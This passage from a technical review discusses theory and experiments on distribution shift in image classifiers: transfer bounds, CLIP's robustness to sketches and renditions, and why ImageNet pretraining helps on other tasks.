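$d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of examples that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For large networks, it is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. Using AlexNet's 60 million parameters for $d$ and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images as the sample size gives about 149. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit it.

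Tighter estimates of the distance would still not produce the linear trend. The distance is one number for the whole set of classifiers, so under the bound each network's error can rise or fall by any amount up to that number. One network's error could rise by the full distance while another's falls by it, so the better network is certain to stay ahead only if its lead is more than twice the distance. For ImageNetV2, where the total variation distance is at least 0.125, the lead on the old pictures would have to be more than 25 points. ResNet-152 led AlexNet by 21.8 points on those pictures, so the simplest bound can't guarantee that it stays ahead. To explain the trend, a theory has to include some fact about the networks, such as how much their mistakes overlap.

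### How much a source picture is worth

The bounds above have another weakness, which isn't specific to neural networks. They add the distance to the source error, so they never fall below that distance, however much source data the developers collect. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, showed that these bounds are often far too pessimistic.

Suppose the source numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the target numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold is 0.5 for both. A learner that sets the threshold at 0.6 is wrong on 5% of source numbers and 10% of target numbers. For any threshold between 0 and 1, the target error is exactly twice the source error, so enough source data can bring both errors as close to 0 as desired. But a threshold of 1 is wrong on 25% of source numbers and 50% of target numbers, so the distance is at least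 0.25, and a bound that adds it never falls below 25%.

Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore compare errors through a power law. The excess error $\mathcal{E}(h)$ of a classifier is its error minus that of the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ on the same distribution. A number $\rho$ is a transfer exponent from $P$ to $Q$ if there is a constant $C$ such that, for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(h) \le \big(C\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)\big)^{1/\rho}$$

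In the threshold example, $\rho = 1$ and $C = 2$. With $\rho = 2$ and $C = 1$, a source excess of 1% allows a target excess of up to 10%, and reducing the target excess to 1% requires a source excess of 0.01%.

The exponent $\rho$ also determines how many target examples a set of source examples is worth. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) derives from Hanneke and Kpotufe's results that, if both distributions have the same best classifier, $n$ source examples are worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples, up to constant factors. With $\rho = 2$, a million source pictures are worth about a thousand target pictures, and a hundred are worth about ten. When the exponent is above 1, each additional source picture is worth less than the one before, whereas Torralba and Efros had estimated a fixed rate of 0.26 PASCAL examples per LabelMe example.

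Unlike total variation, the exponent can change when source and target are swapped. If source examples become very rare near the correct threshold, a learner can't place the threshold precisely, and $\rho$ is large. If the target has plenty of examples there, swapping the two makes transfer easy, because the learner then trains on those examples. When the source has more examples close to the threshold than the target does, the exponent can be below 1, and source data are then more useful than target data. The exponent can also be finite when source and target don't overlap. Suppose linear classifiers through the origin are trained on points on one sphere and tested on points on a larger sphere around the same center. Only a point's direction affects its classification, so $\rho = 1$, although every density ratio is infinite or undefined.

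Hanneke and Kpotufe proved matching lower limits, so no method can do better in general for a given $\rho$. They also found learning procedures that achieve the best rate without needing $\rho$ as an input. But developers can't calculate $\rho$ without target labels, and the limits again depend on the VC dimension, so this theory gives no usable number for a network such as ResNet-50.

The best rate in terms of $\rho$ is no better than what a learner would get by ignoring the less useful of the two datasets. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) explain in *Help Me Help You* when combining them does help. For example, two classifiers might be equally good on the source, but one recognizes the object while the other relies on the color of the background and has an error 25 percentage points higher on the target. No amount of source data alone can show which classifier is better on the target, but about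 a hundred labeled target pictures usually can. The source data have already determined everything else about the better classifier, which a hundred target pictures alone would be far too few to learn.

### Calculating the error exactly

For some simple models, theorists can calculate the target error instead of bounding it. Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated, that feature $i$ has variance $s_i$ in the source and $t_i$ in the target, and that its true weight is $w_i$. With many features and examples, the model learns on average a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\kappa)$ of each true weight, where $\kappa$ shrinks as the training set grows. Apart from a contribution from noise and sampling, the target error is

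$$\sum_i t_i\,w_i^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{s_i+\kappa}\right)^2$$

The model learns a feature's weight almost completely if the feature varies a lot in the source, and much less completely if it barely varies. Take two features with true weights of 1, source variances of 1 and 0.04, and $\kappa = 0.04$. The model learns 96% of the first weight and 50% of the second, and its source error is 0.011. If the two variances are swapped in the target, the error rises to 0.25, about 22 times as much. If the second feature instead stops varying and its variance is added to the first's, the error falls to about a seventh of the source error. In photographs, brightness might be a feature that barely varies in the source. A model trained on photographs taken at noon gets little information about how to respond to darkness, which doesn't affect its error on other noon photographs but raises it on photographs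 taken at night.

Kernel regression follows the same formula, with features that depend on the chosen kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs). In 2021 Nilesh Tripuraneni, Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington derived exact errors under covariate shift for random-feature regression, which resembles a neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. When the model had more features than training examples, they found that its error with the shift was an exact linear function of its error without it. The formula above also gives a line if the shift multiplies every variance by the same factor, because every model's error is then multiplied by that factor too. These lines relate squared errors, not accuracies on the probit scale, so the ImageNet trend is related to these results but doesn't follow from them.

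Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, carried this approach over to a simplified Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The input contains pairs of numbers that follow an unknown linear rule, and the model has to infer the rule from them and apply it to a new case, with no further training. Each rule is a list of weights drawn from a normal distribution, with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ during training and $C_{\text{test}}$ afterwards. They calculated the test error as a part that doesn't depend on how the two line up plus a misalignment term:

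$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \tfrac{1}{d}\,\text{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K})$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights in a rule. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ depends on $C_{\text{train}}$, on the amount of training data and on the noise. It is large in directions where the training rules varied little and small where they varied a lot. Error is therefore higher when test rules differ from each other in ways the training rules rarely did.

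They then trained a small two-layer Transformer without the simplifications and varied the test rules. The misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. A simpler measure that does not account for the limited amount of training data reached 0.96, and a standard measure of similarity between representations reached 0.39.

Training on the test distribution was not always best in the simplified model. When the model saw few rules, it did better if they varied mainly in the directions most important at test time, because it could learn those directions well instead of learning every direction badly. More varied training rules could also raise the error if they were poorly aligned with the test rules. These results come from artificial regression problems, and nobody has an equivalent of $\mathcal{K}$ for ImageNet.

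### When theory does predict good transfer

A small H-delta-H distance guarantees good transfer if some available classifier also does well on both distributions. Developers can check the distance on unlabeled pictures, but they have to assume that such a classifier exists. That assumption is reasonable for ImageNetV2, since the Instagram-trained network does fairly well on both the old and the new pictures. A shared best classifier and a transfer exponent close to 1 also guarantee good transfer, even if the distance is large.

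Another sufficient condition is covariate shift with good coverage, which means that no kind of picture is much rarer in the source than in the target. If no weight $Q(x)/P(x)$ exceeds $W$, the formula for the weighted error gives

$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le W\,\epsilon_P(h)$$

In the pedestrian example, $W$ is 5 for the half-night target, so the bound is 42.5%, a little lower than the 48.5% from total variation. For a model with a source error of 1%, the bound is 5%, compared with 41% from total variation.

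Developers who can't verify any of these conditions might use testable learning with distribution shift, a recent approach that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes. The learner examines the unlabeled target images and either returns a classifier with a guaranteed low error or rejects the target. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because the learner no longer has to succeed on every target.

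A source can cover the target without being very similar to it. The source may contain many kinds of pictures that never occur in the target, and the kinds they share may occur in different proportions, as long as the source has enough of every kind found in the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) therefore argues that forcing source and target features to have the same distribution is often wasteful, and bases its own bound on how far the source covers the target. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the relevant pictures become rarer in the source. If one source picture in a thousand is taken at night, $W$ is 500 for the target in which half the pictures are, so a source error of 0.1% guarantees only that the target error is at most 50%.

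## Do larger training sets make models robust, or do they only make the test images familiar?

Nearly all the models that lose the least accuracy on shifted images were trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Training on such varied images may teach a network to recognize objects in conditions absent from its training data. Alternatively, the web images may already include the sketches, toys and odd angles that fill the test sets. In that case, the models would score well because the test images are hardly different from their training data. Most experiments on this question use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

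### How CLIP learns from captions

A network trained on ImageNet learns to choose among 1,000 fixed classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions. They searched the web for captioned pictures using 500,000 words and phrases, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 pictures for each word or phrase, so that common subjects would not crowd out the rest, and collected 400 million in total.

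CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. At each training step, they process $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, with $N$ = 32,768. Let $u_i$ be the list for picture $i$ and $v_j$ the list for caption $j$. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well the picture and the caption match, and the model's probability that caption $j$ belongs to picture $i$ is

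$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Training raises the probability of the true caption for each picture and, by the same formula with the roles swapped, the probability of the true picture for each caption. The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned, sets how much a small difference in the cosine matters. The loss is called contrastive because the model learns by comparing true pairs with false ones. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to write the caption word by word. Matching is easier, since many different captions would suit the same picture, and models trained this way learned the ImageNet classes about 12 times as efficiently.

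In zero-shot classification, a developer classifies a picture without further training by turning each class name into a short text, such as "a photo of a beagle", and picking the text that best matches the picture. A new set of classes requires only new texts. Suppose the cosines are 0.30 for "beagle", 0.25 for "whippet" and 0.20 for "teapot" (invented values). With $\tau$ = 0.01, the probability of "beagle" is 99.3%.

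The best CLIP model got 76.2% of ImageNet pictures right in this way, without using any of ImageNet's training examples. A ResNet-101 trained on those examples had the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the two models' accuracy differed greatly on other test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
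| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The last row overstates CLIP's advantage because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a very similar model. On ImageNetV2, CLIP's accuracy fell by about half as many points as ResNet-101's.

### The pictures matter more than the captions

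CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions, the use of written class names at test time, and the contrastive loss. The paper rules out the number of pictures, which earlier work had shown to move models only along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on different test data.

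To test whether learning from captions makes models more robust, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from the site for 463,622 of the training pictures. The text for a picture of a payphone, for example, began "A Phone Call at Night". The text contained the class name for 94% of the pictures. Using the same pictures, they then trained models either on the captions, with CLIP's method, or on the class labels. The caption-trained models stayed roughly on the line of ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions did not make them more robust.

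They also ran the reverse experiment, with varied web pictures and hardly any language. They first trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures without using the captions. Then they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, used the matches as labels and discarded the captions. The resulting classifier was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

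Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of varied pictures that nobody has labeled by hand. The small dataset limits the experiment with ImageNet captions. The best of these CLIP models classified only 31.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and captions might contribute more to a stronger model.

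### Quantity, variety and mixtures

Adding another source of pictures to a training set does not always make a model more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) studied CLIP models trained on several web collections and found that a model trained on a mixture of two sources has an effective robustness (its accuracy above the usual trend) between those of models trained on each source alone. For example, if one source gives 10 extra points on sketches and another gives 2, the mixture gives something between 2 and 10. Adding the second source therefore dilutes the benefit of the first, even though the training set is now larger and more varied.

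*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that increasing training set size and network size together considerably improved accuracy on shifted images. This agrees with the other results, since a model can gain accuracy on shifted images by moving up the line, where its accuracy on the original test set rises too.

They are harder to reconcile with *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which also measured effective robustness and found that the quantity of pretraining data was the main influence on it. The choice of classes, the variety of the pictures and their domain had little effect. For example, pretraining on a quarter of the ImageNet classes, with four times as many pictures per class, gave the same robustness as pretraining on all the classes.

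But Ramanujan and colleagues tested their models on a different task. They pretrained networks on one dataset, fine-tuned them on another, and tested them mainly on pictures of animals from automatic wildlife cameras in new places. Their trend line relates accuracy on familiar cameras to accuracy on new ones. They kept the examples of the task and varied the pretraining data, whereas Taori and colleagues removed examples of the task itself when they trained on fewer ImageNet pictures. Pretraining pictures can raise a model above the wildlife trend line even if extra wildlife pictures only move it along that line. The finding may also depend on the task, because in earlier work pretraining on ImageNet had changed the trend for wildlife pictures but not for satellite pictures.

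### Removing the pictures closest to the test

A training set collected from the web may contain the test pictures or others much like them. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of test pictures and estimated that these changed its accuracy very little. But a training picture can closely resemble a test picture without being a near-duplicate, and OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data. Researchers can examine LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the closest training picture was quite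 different, and up to 69% when it was a duplicate.

That correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures caused the success, because a typical drawing of a cat is both easy to recognize and likely to have close relatives on the web. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar pictures and trained the model again. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their lists of numbers in an existing CLIP model. Then, for each test picture, they

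1. found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set,
2. deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one.

The researchers started with a deduplicated version of LAION containing 200 million pictures and added the ImageNet training pictures. They then deleted LAION pictures so that the rest were no closer to any test picture than ImageNet's were. This removed 8.3 million pictures when the test set was ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million when it was ImageNet-R.

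Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its advantage. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. When the 12.4 million pictures closest to six test sets were deleted at once, the model still scored 44.1% on sketches and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

For ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which contain ordinary photographs, there was little to remove because LAION was not noticeably closer to them than ImageNet was. The deletions changed accuracy on each by less than half a point.

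### Removing every drawing

Deleting a drawing of a dog because it resembles a test picture leaves drawings of cats, horses and teapots in the training set, and the model could learn from these how drawings in general relate to real objects. Several of the same researchers therefore removed drawings and similar styles altogether. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) defines natural pictures as those that preserve fine texture. It defines renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, as pictures with flat or simplified textures. The researchers labeled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that sort the unlabeled pictures.

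They set these classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures in each group belonged there, and left out the many pictures that the classifiers could not place with confidence. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because ImageNet-R and several others each contained at least 5% pictures of the wrong kind. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures.

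| Training pictures (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural test pictures (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The random sample also differs from the natural set because it includes the pictures that the classifiers could not place. The training set in the third row therefore differs from the natural set only in having renditions in place of some photographs, and this change alone restored the accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so it seems unlikely to vanish with a few times more photographs.

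The two studies are compatible because they removed different images. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the training set from 2023, they found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, many millions, were renditions. Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs to be trained on plenty of sketches, but not on a close match for each test sketch.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* concludes that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", but this fits only the renditions. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on natural pictures were as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on all of LAION. Neither close matches to the test images nor drawings in the training set explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. Familiarity could still contribute, because web photographs also include cluttered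 rooms and objects seen from odd angles, and nobody has removed all of those from the training data.

In a further experiment, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions, such as drawings, in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding one rendition improved that accuracy much more than adding one photograph.

### Sketches of classes never seen as sketches

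If CLIP learned from sketches of cats what sketches are like, it should recognize a sketch of a dog even if it has seen dogs only in photographs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models mostly on photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, a dataset that depicts the same classes in clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

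| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| The four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Sketches of the tested classes as well | 44.3 |

More varied training images raised accuracy by about 11 points even when none of them were sketches. This gain shows real generalization to a new style, but it closes less than half of the gap to the accuracy in the last row. The best combination without sketches of the tested classes closed about 70% of the gap.

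Oddly, the third row shows that adding sketches made the model slightly worse at sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model may have learned a shortcut, which is to assume that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose by 8.8 points, as this explanation predicts. However, the new sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch, so a difference in the drawings themselves may have contributed.

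They interpret the 2023 result the same way. Deleting the LAION pictures closest to ImageNet-Sketch still left many styles and many sketches of other things in the training set, much as in the fourth row, so accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch should fall only a little.

This kind of generalization can also fail completely. A model recognized 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Kempf and colleagues removed every mention of style from the captions, in case those mentions had led the model to treat doodles as a separate subject, but accuracy on the unseen classes stayed near zero. They then traced which parts of the network contributed most to recognizing each class in each style. The parts used for doodles overlapped less with those used for other styles than the other styles' parts overlapped with each other. If a network handles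 doodles separately, what it learned about dogs from photographs can't help it recognize a doodle of a dog. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because nobody made the network share more parts and checked whether accuracy rose.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. Variety helped them too, but CLIP did consistently better. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions add nothing when the pictures are the same. Kempf and colleagues suggest that detailed captions may be responsible for the difference. So the pictures still seem to be the main cause, with perhaps a smaller contribution from the text.

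### What the model learned from similar pictures

A model may learn little from a training picture that resembles a test picture, for example because the caption didn't name the object. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two predictors of whether a model would classify a test picture correctly. The first was the test picture's similarity to the closest match in LAION-400M, a collection of web images. The second was alignment, the cosine similarity between the pretrained CLIP model's embeddings of the test picture and the text of its correct label.

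They took models fine-tuned with other researchers' methods on some styles or places and tested them on a different one. Similarity to the pretraining pictures predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, measured before fine-tuning, predicted it well, with accuracy rising from almost 0% at the lowest values to nearly 100% at the highest. They then took the test pictures of five datasets and discarded those with alignment below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name in writing. They split the remaining pictures at an alignment of 0.21.

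| Model | Well-aligned pictures (%) | Poorly aligned pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CLIPood, a leading fine-tuning method | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| The same network, also trained on the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Part of the difference between the columns is due to difficulty, because even the model trained on the target did worse on the poorly aligned pictures, which often show the object small in a busy scene. But CLIPood was about 6 points behind that model on the well-aligned pictures and almost 19 points behind on the others. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely mostly on what the model learned in pretraining, and that it learns little from the new data that carries over to another style.

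Alignment is a less independent measure than similarity, though. CLIP classifies pictures by comparing these same cosines, so high alignment with the right label is nearly the same as a correct answer, and we would expect it to predict zero-shot accuracy. It is more informative that alignment still predicts accuracy after fine-tuning. High alignment also doesn't show whether the model has seen many similar pictures or has generalized from different ones.

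### Distortions that hardly occur on the web

Researchers can make test pictures that are unlikely to be in the training set, instead of removing familiar pictures from it. ImageNet-C once did this with blur, noise and compression, but training sets collected from the web contain many blurred and compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet validation pictures, which they grouped into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

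The LAION-C paper gives several reasons to think that its distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. It was easy to find pictures in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, LAION is about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but that is weak evidence, because a familiar distortion can also be hard.

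To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based network on pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after training on the distortions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches pasted over the picture | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
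| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Shifted segments and colors | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The network scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, so its accuracy dropped a great deal on most of the new distortions. It still did far better on all of them than guessing among the 16 classes, which would give about 6%.

People find these pictures difficult too. Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of the 16 classes. On the mosaics, vertical lines and shifted segments, the best person and the best model did about equally well, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better. These scores are the clearest evidence that modern models can cope with unfamiliar changes, since the models had probably never seen these distortions.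 The models still made different mistakes from people, so they probably rely on different cues.

LAION-C doesn't show how much of this ability comes from web pictures, because the 58 models in the comparison differed in size and design as well as training data. The objects were also familiar, because the distorted pictures came from ImageNet and many of the models had been fine-tuned on it.

### Measuring robustness when the training sets differ

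All the comparisons of CLIP with ImageNet models use ImageNet as the in-distribution test. That is correct for networks trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which learned from web data. At equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP may simply be more accurate on everything else. If so, ImageNet accuracy is a poor baseline for predicting CLIP's accuracy on sketches.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes a baseline that uses several in-distribution test sets, one for each kind of training data in the comparison. With ImageNet and one web collection, a model's effective robustness becomes

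$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f),\ \text{acc}_{\text{web}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ now predicts shifted accuracy from two scores, and researchers fit it to many models trained on either collection.

Suppose an ImageNet model and a CLIP model both score 70% on ImageNet. The ImageNet model scores 40% on held-out web pictures and 20% on sketches, while the CLIP model scores 60% and 45%. If the old trend predicts 20% on sketches for any model with 70% on ImageNet, CLIP's effective robustness is 25 points. If the new trend, which also uses the web-picture score, predicts 43% on sketches for a model with CLIP's two scores, its effective robustness is only 2 points.

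With the new measure, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank considerably, so much of their apparent robustness was predictable from their accuracy on web pictures. CLIP is still the better choice for classifying sketches, because the new measure changes only the explanation for its higher score. The measure can't be used to distinguish a model that recognizes sketches because it saw thousands of them from one that learned something more general, as long as both do well on web pictures. Telling them apart requires experiments in which researchers control the training set, like those with LAION-Natural.

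### What counts as out of distribution in 2026

Anyone can look through ImageNet and see that it contains few drawings. LAION is also public, but it is far too large to inspect by eye, so researchers need classifiers to describe it. The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a given picture is new to a model. The meaning of "out of distribution" is clear when the training data are known, or when researchers create pictures that almost certainly did not exist before, but it is much less clear for ordinary photographs shown to a commercial model.

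In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to define "out-of-distribution" for models that learn from open-ended text. They argue that testing these models on unseen classes no longer works, because the models have no fixed list of classes. They instead look for objects that a model probably learned badly, even if the class is common. The object might be a minor part of the scene, such as a bicycle at the edge of a street, or have an unusual form.

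To find these cases, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that links pictures and text, to score how well the labels of objects in everyday and driving photographs matched the pictures. They selected an object if its label matched poorly or if a wrong label matched better. The simple set contains objects selected using only one of the two models, and the hard set contains those selected using both. For each object, they asked both whether the picture contains it and whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

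| Model | Ordinary cases (%) | Simple set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InternVL2.5 (8 billion parameters) | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard set by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary cases by almost 14 points. These models date from about 2024, so the scores don't apply to the leading models of late 2026.

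Lin and colleagues argue that the cases in OODBench really are out of distribution, partly because they found almost no overlap with the training data of 49 out of 50 open models. But the way they chose the cases causes a problem like that of ImageNet-A. They used CLIP and BLIP-2 to select objects that those two models matched poorly, and other models trained in similar ways then did badly on them. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models changed accuracy by only about 2 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of models. But all four learned to match pictures with text, and a small, half-hidden bicycle may be hard for all of them even if their training sets contain millions of small, half-hidden bicycles. OODBench is therefore better evidence that these models miss inconspicuous objects than that such objects are new to them.

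## Why does training on ImageNet help with other tasks, and for which tasks does the help run out?

Most of the tests described so far gave the model no labeled examples from the target data. Developers usually have some, and they typically use them to fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than train a new one from scratch. The usual explanation for why this works is that the network reuses features it learned on ImageNet. That is largely right for photographs of everyday things, but for medical scans, much of the benefit seems to come from the scale of the starting weights.

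### Early layers are general and late layers are specific

A network computes its features in layers, each working on the outputs of the previous one. The first layer responds to small patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle or a blob of color. Networks learn much the same first layer from almost any collection of photographs. The last layer has one output per class, so it is useless for a task with other classes. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured where between these two layers the features stop being general.

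"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. It then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network and froze them, so that further training could not change them. The remaining layers started with random weights and were trained on B. If the new network performs as well on B as one trained entirely on B, the copied features are general enough for B.

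Accuracy could also drop because neighboring layers adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers may not fit frozen lower ones as well. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network itself and retrained the rest on B. Because the task stays the same, any loss must come from splitting the network.

Copying one or two layers barely lowered accuracy in either case. Copying four or five lowered it even in the control, so most of the drop at those layers came from splitting the network between copied and retrained layers. With six or seven copied layers, the control's accuracy nearly recovered, but accuracy with layers from A did not, because those layers had specialized in A's classes. With seven layers from A, accuracy was 8 percentage points below the 62.5% of a network trained on B alone.

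The loss was larger when the tasks were less similar, and it reached 25 points when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Even so, these features were much better than random ones. A network with three or more frozen layers of random weights did little better than guessing.

Freezing the copied layers helps measure them, but developers who want accuracy usually fine-tune them instead. When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned them, the networks with layers from A scored 1.6 points higher on average than networks trained only on B, and 2.1 points higher when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because control networks trained for as long on B alone did not improve in the same way. Pretraining on A therefore helped even when B had 645,000 pictures, though the two tasks were very similar.

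### Which part of ImageNet matters

*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) compared how well networks pretrained on various subsets of ImageNet did on other vision tasks. Cutting the number of pictures or classes lowered transfer performance only slightly, and fine distinctions between classes, such as breeds of dog, were unnecessary. Ramanujan and colleagues' later result on robustness after fine-tuning agrees with this. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether, for a fixed number of pictures, it is better to have more classes or more pictures per class.

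The subject of the pretraining pictures affects which tasks benefit. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) compares ImageNet with Places, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Pretraining on Places gave better results on scene recognition, but pretraining on ImageNet gave better results on tasks far from both datasets. Training on both together gave better results than Places alone but still worse results than ImageNet on the distant tasks, possibly because most of the pictures came from Places.

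The same paper shows that the best layer to take features from depends on the task. The best layer was the last one, layer 8, for classifying the objects in PASCAL VOC, which resemble ImageNet's, and layer 6 for finding pictures similar to a given picture. We would expect this from Yosinski and colleagues' results.

### Better ImageNet networks are better starting points, on web photographs

For years, people assumed that a network with higher ImageNet accuracy would also do better on other tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this with 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets and textures. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The paper compared accuracies $p$ on the scale $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the range near 100% much as the probit scale does.

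| How they used the network | Correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on fixed features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Training the same design from scratch | 0.55 |

The correlations use an average over 12 datasets, so they overstate how well ImageNet accuracy predicts the result on any one of them. The last row shows that a good design has some value without the ImageNet weights. This was clearest for datasets with at least 10,000 training pictures, where the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.29 for smaller ones.

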